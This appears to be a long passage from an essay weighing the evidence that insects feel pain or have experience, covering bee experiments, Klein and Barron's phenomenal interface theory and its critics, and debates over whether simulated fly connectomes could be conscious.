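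Elwood acknowledges a problem with this reply, which is that if opioids had worked in crabs, people would certainly have claimed the result as support for pain. If a positive result would be evidence for pain, a negative one must be at least slight evidence against it. Suppose that, given the doubts about the drug, a bee in pain had a 20% chance of choosing morphine and a bee that feels nothing had a 5% chance. If the prior probability of pain were 0.20, a bee choosing morphine would raise it to 0.50, and a bee not choosing it would lower it to about 0.17. The honeybee result is evidence against pain of about that strength. In a fairer test, researchers would first find a drug that reduces bees' responses to heat without sedating them, then offer it to injured bees.

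### The cost of pain in a small brain

The biologist Shelley Adamo has made the most developed case against insect pain, in *Do insects feel pain?* (2016) and *Is it pain if it does not hurt?* (2019). Engineers can build robots that withdraw from damage, learn to avoid it, protect a damaged part and weigh harm against reward, yet few people think these robots feel pain. Adamo argues, in part, that if a fairly simple program can meet the behavioural criteria for pain, meeting them does not show that an insect feels anything. Researchers have since run trade-off tests on language models as well.

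The other part of the argument is that evolution should favour a small circuit that produces no feeling, if it protects the insect just as well as a larger one that produces pain. Nerve tissue uses a lot of energy, and an insect has little room for it. Human pain involves large networks spread over many brain areas.

The robots bring the likelihood ratio closer to 1. Chittka and his colleagues reply that a robot's designer can copy a behaviour without copying its cause in animals. That is a fair point about robots, but the subtraction model of the hot feeders does not depend on a designer, and natural selection could produce something equally simple.

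Adamo's argument lowers the prior probability that insects feel pain, because of the extra neurons that feeling would require. It assumes that feeling needs neurons of its own. If pain is what it is like for a brain to rank damage against everything else it is dealing with, then an insect that already does the ranking needs no more neurons to feel pain. Nobody knows how many neurons the ranking takes, and the large human networks may be a poor guide, since people use far more neurons than bees for nearly everything, including telling two colours apart. Adamo's argument would be much stronger if someone could show that a felt response needs circuits that a trade-off does not.

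Someone who finds Adamo persuasive might start with a probability of 0.05 instead of 0.20. Even if trade-offs, grooming and lasting sensitivity together had a likelihood ratio of 3, they would raise that probability to only about 0.14.

### Bumblebees that lick their lips

Nearly all this work concerns bad states, but in July 2026 a team from China and Australia published a study of a possible good one. In mammals, psychologists distinguish wanting, the drive to get something, from liking, the reaction to having it. They measure liking by facial reactions. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* explains that rats and human infants stick out their tongues after tasting something sweet and gape after tasting something bitter.

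Bumblebees have rigid faces but can move their mouthparts. Barron (2026), in *Bees ‘facial expressions’ may be a sign of their inner lives*, describes an experiment in which researchers gave bees from 18 colonies drops of plain, sweet, salty and bitter water and filmed them in slow motion. After a sweet drop, a bee kept pushing its tongue out and pulling it back even when the drop was gone. After a salty one, it backed away, shook its head and wiped its tongue.

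These could have been fixed reactions to sugar and salt, so the team tested whether dehydrated bees would react differently to the same salty taste. They dehydrated bees by briefly warming them to 40 °C. The bees then drank the salty water and made the tongue movements that normally follow sugar.

The researchers then altered the bees' brain chemistry. Dopamine and octopamine made bees more eager for sugar but did not increase the tongue movements afterwards. An endocannabinoid, one of a family of chemicals that affect appetite and mood in mammals, increased the tongue movements without making bees more eager. Smithsonian magazine's *Bumblebees Seem to ‘Lick Their Lips’ After Sweet Treats* reports that the endocannabinoid made bees less eager, but Barron, a co-author of the study, says only that they were not more reactive.

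A single quantity such as arousal or hunger cannot explain the results, because each response rose without the other. The results also count against the most mundane explanation of the tongue movements, that the bee is searching for more sugar. If it were, a chemical that makes bees keener on sugar should have made them search harder.

In 1978, however, Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren, who adapted the taste test for rats, found that rats without a working forebrain still stuck out their tongues at sugar and gaped at quinine. If a rat needs its forebrain to feel pleasure, it can make the facial expressions of liking without feeling any.

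Ralph Adolphs, who helped define emotion primitives, makes a similar distinction. Wang (2026), in *蜜蜂拥有内心世界*, a Chinese news report, quotes him as saying that the bees evaluate tastes flexibly but that the experiments do not establish pleasure as people understand it. He points out that actors can fake expressions and that people with facial paralysis still have emotions. He thinks bees have bee emotions, not mammalian ones. Because he defines an emotion by what it does, this leaves open whether a bee enjoys the sugar. Barron also says the study does not settle whether bees feel liking or disliking, though he thinks it adds to the evidence that insects have some kind of inner life.

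## Klein and Barron's proposal for how an insect brain could support experience

Ten years before he co-authored the study of bumblebees' tongues, Andrew Barron and the philosopher Colin Klein argued that insects have experience, based mainly on how their brains work. Behaviour alone is weak evidence, because a simple robot can copy a fly's jump or a bee's trade-off. But if people have experience because part of the brain does a certain job, and an insect's brain does the same job, then the insect probably has experience too.

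Barron and Klein set out the argument in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2016. Klein and Barron (2016) restated it in *Insects have the capacity for subjective experience*, written for a journal that publishes replies, and 19 commentaries followed. Klein and Barron use "subjective experience" to mean minimal awareness.

### The 2016 argument

The argument has four premises:

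1. In people, the capacity for experience depends on the midbrain and closely connected structures below the cortex, not on the cortex itself.
2. These structures support experience because they combine information about the surroundings, the body's movements and its needs into one model.
3. The insect brain builds a model of the same kind.
4. Any animal whose brain builds such a model has the capacity for experience.

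Premises 3 and 4 together imply that insects have the capacity for experience. Premises 1 and 2, which come from the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker, support premise 4.

In 2007 Merker argued that people can be conscious without a cortex. He drew partly on children with hydranencephaly, a condition in which fluid fills most of the space where the cortex should be. Some of these children smile, fuss and respond differently to familiar people. Decades earlier, the surgeon Wilder Penfield had removed large areas of cortex from epilepsy patients under local anaesthetic, and they stayed conscious. Klein and Barron add that the capacity for experience does not seem to depend reliably on any one part of the cortex, but is sensitive to midbrain damage. They also say that many general anaesthetics act mainly below the cortex.

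Klein and Barron distinguish the capacity for experience from its contents. Someone who loses the visual cortex may lose conscious sight but can still hear music and feel a headache. Even the loss of sight can be partly an indirect effect of the damage. In 1966 James Sprague found that cats without the visual cortex on one side ignored things on the opposite side, but noticed them again after he damaged one half of the superior colliculus in the midbrain. Apparently the other half had been able to guide the cat all along, but something had been inhibiting it.

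Merker's explanation of why the midbrain matters starts with a problem caused by movement. When an animal turns its head, the whole scene sweeps across its eyes, and the animal has to distinguish this sweep from the movement of things around it. Hearing and touch raise the same problem. A brain can solve it more accurately and with less processing in one model that combines the senses than separately for each sense. If the model also includes hunger, thirst and other needs, the brain can use it to choose what to approach or avoid. Merker thinks that such a model makes experience possible by giving the animal a single point of view on the world.

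Klein and Barron then match the parts of this system with parts of the insect brain.

| Job | Vertebrates | Insects |
|---|---|---|
| Locating the moving animal among the things around it | Superior colliculus | Central complex |
| Signalling hunger and other needs | Hypothalamus | Small clusters of neurons that release dopamine, octopamine and similar chemicals |
| Changing responses through learning | Basal ganglia and parts of the midbrain | Mushroom bodies |
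| Choosing between competing actions | Basal ganglia | Protocerebrum, the region that connects the others |

The insect brain's anatomy looks quite different, but in Macquarie University's *Insects could shed light on evolution of consciousness*, Barron says, "It's doing the same job."

Merker did not extend his theory to insects in 2007, relying on an older account in which the insect brain mainly collects sensory signals while the ganglia along the nerve cord select the actions. Klein and Barron reply that small injuries near the central complex can stop an insect from moving of its own accord. The jewel wasp produces this effect when it stings a cockroach in the brain. The cockroach can still walk, but it rarely does until the wasp leads it away by an antenna. This is good evidence that an insect's brain controls when the insect walks, but it does not show that the brain uses a unified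 model to do this.

Klein and Barron think the number of neurons matters only if there are too few to do the job, though others doubt that so few could support experience. The human nucleus accumbens, one part of the reward system, is larger than an entire honeybee brain, but bees do a comparable job with a handful of widely branching neurons.

Birch calls this approach "theory-heavy", and its conclusion does depend heavily on the theory. Suppose someone gives premise 3 a probability of 0.7 and premise 4 a probability of 0.5, and treats them as independent. The argument then succeeds with a probability of 0.35. If it fails, insects might still have experience for some other reason, say with a probability of 0.10, which brings the total to 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.10, or about 0.42. Someone who gives premise 4 a probability of only 0.1 and keeps the other numbers would get 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.10, or about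 0.16. Two people could therefore agree on everything about insect brains and still reach very different probabilities because they disagree about Merker's theory.

### A bee's choice, step by step

In *Phenomenal interface theory*, Klein and Barron (2025) argue that a mobile animal has to estimate what each of its possible actions is worth, which requires combining information that starts out in very different forms. They call the system that combines this information a phenomenal interface. In insects, they identify it with the central complex and mushroom bodies working together.

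Consider a honeybee over a meadow. It could collect nectar, collect pollen or go home, and there is a dark shape near the best flowers that might be a predator. The bee first has to correct for its own movement:

movement left to explain = movement across the eye − movement expected from the bee's own turn

If the bee turns left at 100 degrees per second, the scene should slide right at 100 degrees per second. If the dark shape slides right at 130, the turn doesn't account for the other 30. Either the shape is moving, or it is close enough to shift noticeably as the bee flies past. Fruit flies make this kind of correction. When a fly turns, a copy of the motor command reaches the visual system and cancels the visual motion that the turn should produce. A gust of wind moves the insect without a motor command, so the insect has to detect that movement in some other way.

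The bee's brain also has to put its information into a common framework. Its eyes locate a flower relative to its head, but its memory of the route gives the direction of the hive relative to the sun. Suppose the bee is flying due east, a compass bearing of 90 degrees, with the flower 30 degrees to its left and the hive on a bearing of 200 degrees. The hive is then 110 degrees to its right, so both places can be represented as turns the bee could make. Merker sometimes suggests that the framework must be a map like this one, but Klein and Barron allow any form of representation that does the job, and expect bees and ants to use different ones.

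The next component of the proposal is value. The mushroom bodies store what the bee has learned about each kind of flower, and other neurons adjust this information to the bee's current needs. Fruit flies, for example, are attracted to the smell of food only when they are hungry.

The result is an estimate for each action. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn from reward, write the expected value of action *a* in situation *s* as Q(s, a). Here Q is a vector, a list with a separate entry for each thing that matters to the bee. These figures are made up:

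| Action | Nectar gained | Pollen gained | Chance of being caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit nectar flowers | 8 | 0 | 2% |
| Visit pollen flowers | 0 | 8 | 2% |
| Visit a mixed patch | 3 | 3 | 2% |
| Visit the best flowers, near the dark shape | 10 | 4 | 20% |
| Go home | 0 | 0 | 1% |

A bee that always put safety first would go home every time, and its colony would starve. Adding up the entries with fixed weights works better. If nectar has a weight of w and pollen a weight of 1 − w, the nectar flowers score 8w, the pollen flowers 8(1 − w) and the mixed patch 3. Whatever w is, either the nectar flowers or the pollen flowers score at least 4, so the bee would never choose the mixed patch. But if the colony urgently needed some of both, the mixed patch could be the best safe choice. This is why Klein and Barron argue that an animal with several changing needs should not reduce everything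 to one simple sum.

Klein and Barron's theory does not cover how the bee finally chooses between the vectors or how it learns from the result. Learning is a hard problem because the colony benefits only when the bee returns to the hive, long after it chose the flower.

The hot-feeder experiment does not test this part of the theory, because a bee that subtracted a penalty for heat from the value of sugar would make the same choices as the bumblebees did. A better test would offer bees a mix of two foods that no weighted sum of the two could favour, and see whether they took it when the colony lacked both. A robot could pass this test by comparing the amount of the scarcer food in each option, so a positive result would be much stronger evidence for the account of how bees choose than for the claim that they have experience.

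### Following a gradient and seeing an image

A worm following a smell can manage with much less. It can compare the concentration C now with the concentration a moment ago:

change = C(t) − C(t − Δt)

The worm keeps going if the change is positive and turns if it is negative. Its own movement produces the change, but the worm doesn't need to correct for that movement, because it only has to detect whether things are getting better. An image-forming eye does need a correction, because every turn shifts the whole image. Without one, every flower would seem to move whenever the bee did. Klein and Barron even say that image-forming eyes are useless without it.

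The two-sensor vehicle described earlier is like the worm. It responds to each new pair of light readings and never has to work out which changes it caused. Søvik and Perry (2016), in *The evolutionary history of consciousness*, also note that a robot tracking a light would not meet Klein and Barron's requirement. To meet it, an animal has to bring its senses and movements together centrally, so that it can keep track of how it moves through space and how things move around it.

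Klein and Barron think that the nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans* has no experience, although it has a central nervous system and can learn. It cannot tell where objects are relative to itself. When hungry, it moves around more, but at random, while a hungry ant or bee returns to where it once found food. The worm's drives interact; for example, food smells attract it less after a meal. But these drives mostly operate in parallel and inhibit one another, without a common framework for comparing actions.

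Box jellyfish are a harder case because they have eyes with lenses and hunt actively. Klein and Barron deny that they have experience because each sense organ steers the nearby muscles by itself. Their eyes also cast some doubt on the claim that image-forming eyes need a central correction. A heavy crystal keeps some of them pointing upwards however the body tilts, so the way an eye hangs can provide part of this correction. If other simple arrangements can provide the rest, good eyes are weaker evidence of a phenomenal interface than the theory suggests.

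On Klein and Barron's theory, a headless cockroach has no experience, however well it learns to hold up its leg, because it has neither a central complex nor mushroom bodies. A fly's fastest take-off needn't involve the interface. A bee that returns to a remembered flower when it is hungry is a much better candidate for experience.

Insects, crustaceans and arachnids all have versions of the central complex, so it is probably very old. Many other animal groups have no comparable centre. Søvik and Perry say that either a distant common ancestor had such a centre and most of its descendants lost it, or similar centres evolved more than once. They think the evidence favours the second explanation. They also suggest studying extremely small insects, some of which lost most of their brain during evolution, to see whether the integration survives with so few neurons.

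### The assumed link to experience

Klein and Barron do not explain why a phenomenal interface should feel like anything. They acknowledge that they assume activity in certain kinds of structure is sufficient for consciousness, and then try to describe what those structures do. They compare their work with the geneticist T. H. Morgan's, which used the positions of genes on chromosomes to explain why some traits tend to be inherited together. Morgan assumed that chromosomes had something to do with heredity, though he did not know how they carried it.

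Klein and Barron offer some support for the assumption by pointing to two similarities between experience and the interface, which they take as evidence that they have described the right process. Experience has a point of view, and the interface represents the world from the animal's position. Things can be experienced as attractive or unpleasant, and the interface gives things a value that depends on the animal's needs and past.

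The similarities are suggestive, but Morgan had a better way to test his theory. It predicted how many fruit flies would inherit each combination of traits, and he could count them. Nobody can count experiences in bees, but researchers might be able to test the theory of consciousness in people. It claims that information in the cortex becomes conscious only when it enters the interface below. If people could report seeing something while that route was blocked, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

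### Doubts about the evidence from people

The philosopher Sean Allen-Hermanson, who had earlier described bees as natural zombies, argues in *Is cortex unnecessary?* (2016) that Klein and Barron overestimate their evidence that consciousness doesn't require a cortex. He points out that one study they cite, in which Långsjö and colleagues scanned people waking from anaesthesia, describes minimal cortical activity as necessary for consciousness.

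Klein and Barron (2016), in *Insect consciousness*, answer that the emphasis should be on "minimal". According to the same study, a basic conscious state returns before the cortex has recovered enough for rich experience. The scans showed very little cortical activity outside the anterior cingulate, a strip of cortex near the midline. People with damage to both sides of this region may hardly move or speak, but there is substantial evidence that they are still conscious.

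This is a fair correction, but minimal cortical activity is still some activity. More generally, evidence from anaesthesia and brain injury leaves open the possibility that the midbrain only switches on the cortex, and the cortex produces experience. Cutting a computer's power supply similarly stops every program, although none of them runs in the power supply. Children with hydranencephaly are better evidence because so little of their cortex is left. But many still have some, and they cannot describe what they feel, so observers have to infer experience from smiles and crying, just as they have to infer it from behaviour in insects.

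Christopher Hill thinks these inferences fail in both cases. In *Insects* (2016), he argues that the midbrain supports behaviour far more primitive than the behaviour that seems to depend on consciousness, and that insect behaviour only weakly resembles conscious human behaviour. Klein and Barron do not think any behavioural test can settle the matter by itself, and want to know how the brain produces the behaviour.

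Mallatt and Feinberg's commentary, *Insect consciousness: Fine-tuning the hypothesis*, is friendly, but they call some of Merker's ideas controversial. They suggest that in mammals the cortex took over functions that older structures once performed, so a person might need a cortex for experience although an insect does not. Klein and Barron welcome this idea. It would protect their conclusion about insects from some of the evidence about people, but it would also weaken their main reason for that conclusion, that people can have experience without a cortex.

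### Missing circuits

In *Phenomenal consciousness in insects?* (2016), the neuroscientist Brian Key, who also denies that fish feel pain, rejects Klein and Barron's starting point. He says that no plausible theory of consciousness puts experience in the midbrain, so an insect brain's resemblance to it is no reason to attribute experience to insects. He proposes looking instead for two kinds of circuit. One, an observer network, monitors the brain's own processing of sensory signals. The other turns detailed images into summaries small enough for working memory, which holds information for use after the stimulus has gone.

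Klein and Barron reply that insects already seem to have much of this. Neurons in the visual and smell areas summarise incoming signals, and central areas send signals back to the sensory ones. They are suspicious of the observer network because it sounds like a second brain watching the first. If the first network needs an observer before it can be conscious, it is unclear why the observer does not need one too.

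Key and colleagues made the requirement more specific in *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* (2021). They argue that experience requires a hierarchy of forward models, which are circuits that predict what will happen next, such as how a turn will shift the scene. They also argue that the fruit fly's brain lacks the connections to build such a hierarchy for harmful stimuli, and conclude that fruit flies, and insects with similar brains, cannot feel pain. They use the human cortex to identify the kind of computation that produces experience and then look for that computation in the fly, without requiring the fly to have a cortex.

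Both sides therefore agree that experience depends on how a brain processes information. Insects have some forward models. For example, neurons in a dragonfly's visual system become more responsive just ahead of a moving target, where the target is about to be. The two sides disagree about whether experience needs a hierarchy of forward models, and a wiring diagram of a fly can't settle that. The evidence that experience needs such a hierarchy comes from people, whose brains have many features that experience may not require.

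Klein and Barron's original argument did not cover pain, but they think insects obviously feel it in a basic sense, since a sensation that protects the body is as fundamental as hunger. This inference is hasty, because an animal can have experience without being able to feel pain.

### Robots with body models

Shelley Adamo, who also argues that pain would require too many resources for a small brain, objects to Klein and Barron's definition of experience as unusually liberal. In *Subjective experience in insects* (Adamo, 2016), she says people could use it to argue that some modern robots have experience.

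Holk Cruse and Malte Schilling had built a control network that seemed to show this. The network, reaCog, runs a six-legged robot. It contains a model of the robot's whole body, which it uses to coordinate the joints and correct faulty sensor readings. It can also try out new movements in this model before making them, an ability nobody had shown in insects. In *No proof for subjective experience in insects*, Cruse and Schilling (2016) say that reaCog should have experience by Klein and Barron's standard. They found grounds for attributing some access consciousness to it, but none for attributing experience.

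Klein and Barron could answer that their model must include the animal's needs, and a walking robot may have none. But an engineer could easily make the robot respond to a low battery, as W. Grey Walter's tortoise did. Klein and Barron later answered that a system must also solve the problem in the right way. Room-cleaning robots move, locate themselves and build maps, but Klein and Barron think it unlikely that they use the same kind of process as an insect.

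This could be true, but Klein and Barron describe that process, which they label π, as still unknown. Until someone works out what π is, nobody can check whether a robot has it, and it is hard to be sure that insects do. Klein and Barron accept that whether any artificial system has π is an open question. Their theory therefore gives a reason to doubt that existing robots have experience, but no way to determine whether a particular robot does.

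One of Cruse and Schilling's two further objections draws on a 1962 experiment in which people learned to press a button when they saw one square, but not when they saw two squares on either side of that position. The experimenters then showed the single square for about 30 milliseconds, followed by the other two. Participants said they had seen only the two squares, but they pressed the button anyway. If people can respond to a square without experiencing it, similar processing in insects may not involve experience either. As with blindsight, however, this shows only that one response can occur without experience, not that a whole brain with a phenomenal interface can lack it.

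The other objection, which concerns insects, weakens the 2016 argument more. Cruse and Schilling argue that ants and bees can navigate with simple, separate mechanisms. One memory gives the direction and distance to food, another links a familiar view with a direction to move, and neither has to be part of a unified model. Klein and Barron had already said that by "model" they mean an ongoing process rather than a stored picture, and the 2025 theory no longer depends on a map. This makes their view more compatible with what researchers know about insect navigation, but also harder to refute.

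Some critics think the burden of proof lies entirely with Klein and Barron. They appeal to a rule of the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan, who wrote that we should not explain behaviour by a higher mental process if a lower one will do. Klein and Barron reply that this assumes experience is a higher process. If it is ancient and widespread, as they think, the rule is no reason to deny it to insects. The reply is good, but the claim that insects have experience still needs positive evidence, and Klein and Barron's evidence is only as good as Merker's theory.

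### What other theories imply

Researchers do not agree on a theory of consciousness even for people. The main alternatives have different implications for insects, and some have surprising ones for a vehicle with two light sensors.

| Theory | Do insects have experience? | Does the two-sensor vehicle? |
|---|---|---|
| Phenomenal interface | Yes | No |
| Global workspace | Depends on the version | No |
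| Higher-order | Probably not, on demanding versions | No |
| Unlimited associative learning | Yes, at least in some species | No sign of it |
| Integrated information | Probably | No, unless it contains a feedback loop |
| Panpsychism | Usually yes | Its smallest parts do, but perhaps not the vehicle |

In global workspace theory, many specialised processes run unconsciously, and information becomes conscious when it wins a competition for attention and becomes available to all of them. Some versions place this workspace in the human cortex, which would exclude insects if no other structure could serve the same function. A version that requires only that information be shared in the right way might include a bee, if the sight of a flower reaches its circuits for memory, steering and feeding together. Klein and Barron at first assumed that insects could not meet the theory's requirements,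 but a commentary by Murray Shanahan persuaded them that the theory might have more in common with their own view. The vehicle has neither competition nor sharing, because each sensor drives one motor.

Higher-order theories set a stricter condition, that a state is conscious only if the creature also represents itself as being in that state. A bee looking at a flower would have to represent its own seeing as well as the flower. The honeybees that left difficult visual tasks are not clear evidence of this because, as Barron acknowledges, a bee may leave whenever neither option attracts it more than the other. On demanding versions of the theory, insects probably don't meet this condition, and human newborns may not either. The vehicle falls far short of it, because even with the extra variable for whether it can fly, it would represent something about its body but nothing about its own sensing.

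Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka regard unlimited associative learning as a sign that experience has evolved. An animal with this ability can learn about new combinations of features and new sequences of actions, and can build further learning on what it has learned. They think most vertebrates, some arthropods (including insects such as honeybees), and octopuses and their relatives have it. Learning to hold up a leg to avoid a shock is far too limited to count. The vehicle learns nothing, but failing to show the ability doesn't prove that experience is absent, because the ability is a sign of experience, not a definition of it.

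According to the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, experience depends on how far the parts of a system affect one another as a whole. He calls the measure of this Φ (phi). Calculating it requires finding the division of the system that makes the least difference to what the system does. A system of n parts can be divided into two groups in 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways, which is already about 537 million for 30 parts, so nobody can calculate Φ exactly for a fly. But the insect brain is full of feedback loops, so its Φ is probably above zero.

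The vehicle's signals run only from sensors to motors, so its Φ is zero. Its turns change the light that reaches the sensors, but that loop runs outside the vehicle. If an engineer connected the two motor circuits so that each affected the other, the vehicle might have a tiny amount of experience, even if it drove exactly as before. Klein and Barron reject this approach. They think experience depends on which information a brain integrates and how the brain uses it, and that no existing machine, as far as anyone knows, meets the threshold for experience.

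Panpsychists such as Galen Strawson hold that experience is a basic feature of the physical world, present in some form even in its smallest parts. This does not mean that the vehicle as a whole has a point of view, any more than a crowd of conscious people has a single mind. Panpsychists need a further theory of when small experiences combine into a larger one, and they disagree about what it should be. Until they have one, they will find it as hard as anyone else to establish that a bee has experience, and the fact that it turns towards a light does not help them do so.

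## Simulated flies and language models

If experience depends on what a brain computes, a computer that performed the same computations as a fly's brain might have experience too. In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video that seemed to show something close to this. A virtual fly walked across sand towards slices of banana, stopping to clean itself on the way, and began to eat, while a cloud of dots beside it represented its brain activity. Eon called the result "a copy of a biological brain" in a statement quoted by Gizmodo, but it claimed much less in its technical account.

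### What Eon's fly contains

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the team mostly joined models other researchers had published. The brain is a 2024 model by Philip Shiu and colleagues, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections taken from a fly connectome. The body is NeuroMechFly, a virtual fly with 87 joints built from an X-ray scan of a real one. A physics program calculates how the body moves and what it touches.

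The model neurons are very simple. Each has a voltage V that leaks away over time, like the level in the leaky bucket that described a fly's wariness after a shadow. When other neurons fire, they push V up or down:

new V = old V × e^(−Δt/τ) + w × (A₁ + A₂ + …)

Here Δt is the time since the last update and τ sets the speed of the leak. Each A is the number of synapses from a neuron that has just fired, counted as negative if that neuron is inhibitory. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and V returns to zero. The synapse counts come from the connectome, but w, the effect of one synapse, is the same for every synapse. Shiu's team found its value by trial and error, according to *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026).

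Suppose w is 0.3 millivolts, τ is 20 milliseconds and the threshold is 7 millivolts. A neuron with ten synapses onto another then adds 3 millivolts to the second neuron's V each time it fires. If the first neuron fires every 5 milliseconds, V reaches 3.0, 5.3 and then 7.2 millivolts, so the second neuron fires at the third signal. If the first fires every 20 milliseconds, V never gets above about 4.7 millivolts and the second doesn't fire. These values are illustrative, but they show how synapse counts can be turned into a working network.

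Events in the virtual world activate the simulated fly's sensory neurons. The brain model then runs for 15 milliseconds, a few of its output neurons set commands for the body, and the body moves for 15 milliseconds. The movement changes what the fly senses, and the cycle repeats.

| Behaviour | What goes into the brain model | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Walking and turning towards food | Taste | Descending neurons for speed and steering |
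| Cleaning the antennae | Virtual dust, which activates touch neurons | Descending neurons for grooming |
| Eating | Sugar on the legs or mouthparts | A motor neuron for the mouthparts |
| Escape | Activity in looming-sensitive neurons | Escape neurons fire, but the body does not yet respond |

Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, turn the brain model's commands into leg movements. Eon Systems compares this to predicting where a car will go from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine. The team chose by hand how strongly each output neuron affects the body, and it used only a handful of a fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons.

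The simulated fly has a model of the visual system, but Eon calls its activity "decorative" because it hardly affects what the fly does. So the fly in the video could not have dodged a hand. Even if its escape behavior were connected, a 15-millisecond cycle would be too coarse for a real fly's short take-off, which lasts less than 7 milliseconds.

Eon also says that its virtual fly largely lacks internal states, learning and hormones. These gaps matter more to the question of experience than the blurred timing does, because dopamine and octopamine help determine whether a fly with damaged wings hides from the light, and the most interesting evidence from insects concerns states that outlast a threat and change later choices. The virtual fly reproduces feeding and grooming, which are weak markers of experience, but leaves out most of what could produce stronger markers.

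### A worm's brain in a fly's body

About two weeks after the video, Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and her team posted a preprint on what they called a digital sphinx. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* describes how they connected a virtual fly body to a simulation of the nervous system of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a nematode with 302 neurons, and then trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into movements of the fly's legs. The virtual fly walked, although no part of its "brain" came from a fly.

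Realistic walking is poor evidence that a simulation has captured a fly's brain. Srinivas Turaga, who leads a group at the Janelia Research Campus, told The Transmitter that any random network might produce a walking fly if it were connected to NeuroMechFly the way Eon's was. Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, accepted that the virtual fly is not a full copy and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model.

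The article says that Eon used deep reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and reward, but Eon's post describes hand-chosen links and controllers trained by imitation. The objection to the walking holds either way, because the walking came from training. It is weaker for the simulated fly's feeding and grooming, because Shiu's brain model had already produced the corresponding neural activity without a body.

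A proper control would run the same simulation with the connections shuffled. Researchers have begun to do this with a newer connectome, but on artificial tasks rather than fly behaviour. According to *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026), one preprint from October 2026 found that networks with real fly wiring did better on two cognitive tasks than networks in which each neuron kept its number of connections but got different partners. Another study found no consistent advantage from fly wiring when networks had to turn data into short codes.

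### The male connectome and the game of Doom

That newer connectome comes from a male fly and includes the ventral nerve cord, which Eon's brain model lacks. The preprint *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) first described it. The finished paper appeared on 3 September 2026 and reports 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types. Anyone can download the wiring, and the main file is only 1.1 gigabytes.

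The next day Evan Sinclair Smith, a graduate student at Georgia Tech, posted a video of the connectome moving a fly around the game Minecraft. *A Digital Fly Brain Has Taken Over the Internet* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that other people soon had it doing tasks such as parallel parking, trading bitcoin and cutting doner kebab. In one project it played Doom, a shooting game in which enemies can hurt the player. TechSpot's *Google mapped a fly's nervous system* (2026) reports that damage in the game stimulates two of the simulated dopamine neurons as a training signal.

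In the game, the stimulation raises a number in two of the 166,700 units, and the developer's software determines what happens next. It is easy to describe this as hurting the fly, and some dopamine neurons in living flies do carry a punishment signal. But people would probably call the same activity pleasure if the developer had connected those two units to winning.

The demonstrations still made some people uneasy. Patrick Mineault, who writes about neuroscience and AI, mentions a Reddit user who suggested that people were torturing the virtual fly. Mineault answers that "virtual fly brains are not conscious". He gives two technical reasons not to take the demonstrations at face value.

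One reason is that most of the projects whose code he could find do not run a full loop from sensing to movement. The fly that plays Beat Saber, a game of slicing blocks to music, was overtrained on a single track and makes little use of what it sees. Other projects put a very flexible trained program on top of the connectome, or train the connections themselves, so the fly's wiring has little effect on the result. The other reason is that a connectome records how many synapses join two neurons but not how strong or slow those synapses are, or how each neuron behaves electrically.

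These are good reasons not to assume that the simulations are as likely as a fly to have experiences. They do not by themselves show that the simulations feel nothing, since that also depends on what experience requires. In *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*, Webb (2026) similarly thinks the connectome is unlikely to be sentient. He does not want people to stop playing with it, but he would like them to show it some respect, partly because later simulations may be based on a cat or a human baby.

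At least one hobbyist has built a fuller loop between sensing and movement. *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) describes a small walking robot controlled by a simulation of the male fly connectome, with a webcam for visual input. When something in the picture expands, software stimulates the simulated LC4 and LPLC2 neurons, the two types that signal an approaching object in a living fly. Motion sensors on the robot feed into the simulated fly's sense of balance, a connection that the builder says the Doom and Super Mario 64 versions lack.

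This setup is closer to a fly than a video game is, but much of the processing still happens outside the connectome. Software detects the expansion, which the optic lobe does in a real fly. The activity of the leg neurons sets only two motor speeds, left and right, as in Braitenberg's cart.

### What a faithful simulation would show

Suppose someone fixed all of this, and the simulated fly hid when its virtual wings were glued and stayed jumpy after a shadow, without being trained to do either. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* raises the question of what it would mean to upload an animal, and passing such tests would be a reasonable part of the answer. Success would be excellent evidence that the simulation contained the causes of the fly's behaviour. Nobody would have programmed fear into it, but a faithful simulation of a human brain would also talk about being afraid without anyone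 having programmed in fear.

Functionalists think a mental state is whatever plays a certain role, regardless of what it is made of. For them, if the fly has experience, so does a simulation that reproduces the right roles. Eon takes this view of the perfect human brain simulation it aims to build in the long term, which it believes would be conscious.

The philosopher David Chalmers argued for this kind of view in 1995. He imagined replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job, so that the person's behaviour never changes. If experience faded along the way, the person would at some stage sincerely describe bright colours while seeing only dull ones. Chalmers finds it implausible that a rational person could be so wrong about their own experience.

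The argument is weaker for a fly, because a fly makes no claims about its experience. That experience could fade without the fly being wrong about anything. A functionalist would first have to establish the point for people, then extend it to flies.

Supporters of integrated information theory reject the conclusion even for people, because a computer's physical parts affect one another in much the same way whatever program it runs. In *Dissociating artificial intelligence from artificial consciousness* (2024), Findlay, Marshall and colleagues compared a network of a few logic units with a simple computer that simulated it perfectly. By the theory's measures, the two were not equivalent in experience. If this is right, an ordinary computer running a perfect simulation of a fly would not have the fly's experience, but a machine with a separate physical circuit for each neuron might, even though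 an observer could not tell the two apart by their behaviour.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) that experience probably depends on being alive, and in particular on how an organism keeps its own body going. Eon's fly eats banana, but it doesn't digest the food and wouldn't be harmed by going without it. A more detailed simulation could include a gut and starvation, but on this view that would make no difference, because simulating these processes doesn't make them happen.

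Functionalists can reply that simulating some processes also carries them out. A simulated calculator, for example, actually adds. The two sides disagree about whether experience is more like addition or more like digestion, which a simulation only models. No test on a simulated fly would settle this, because both sides expect the same behavior from it.

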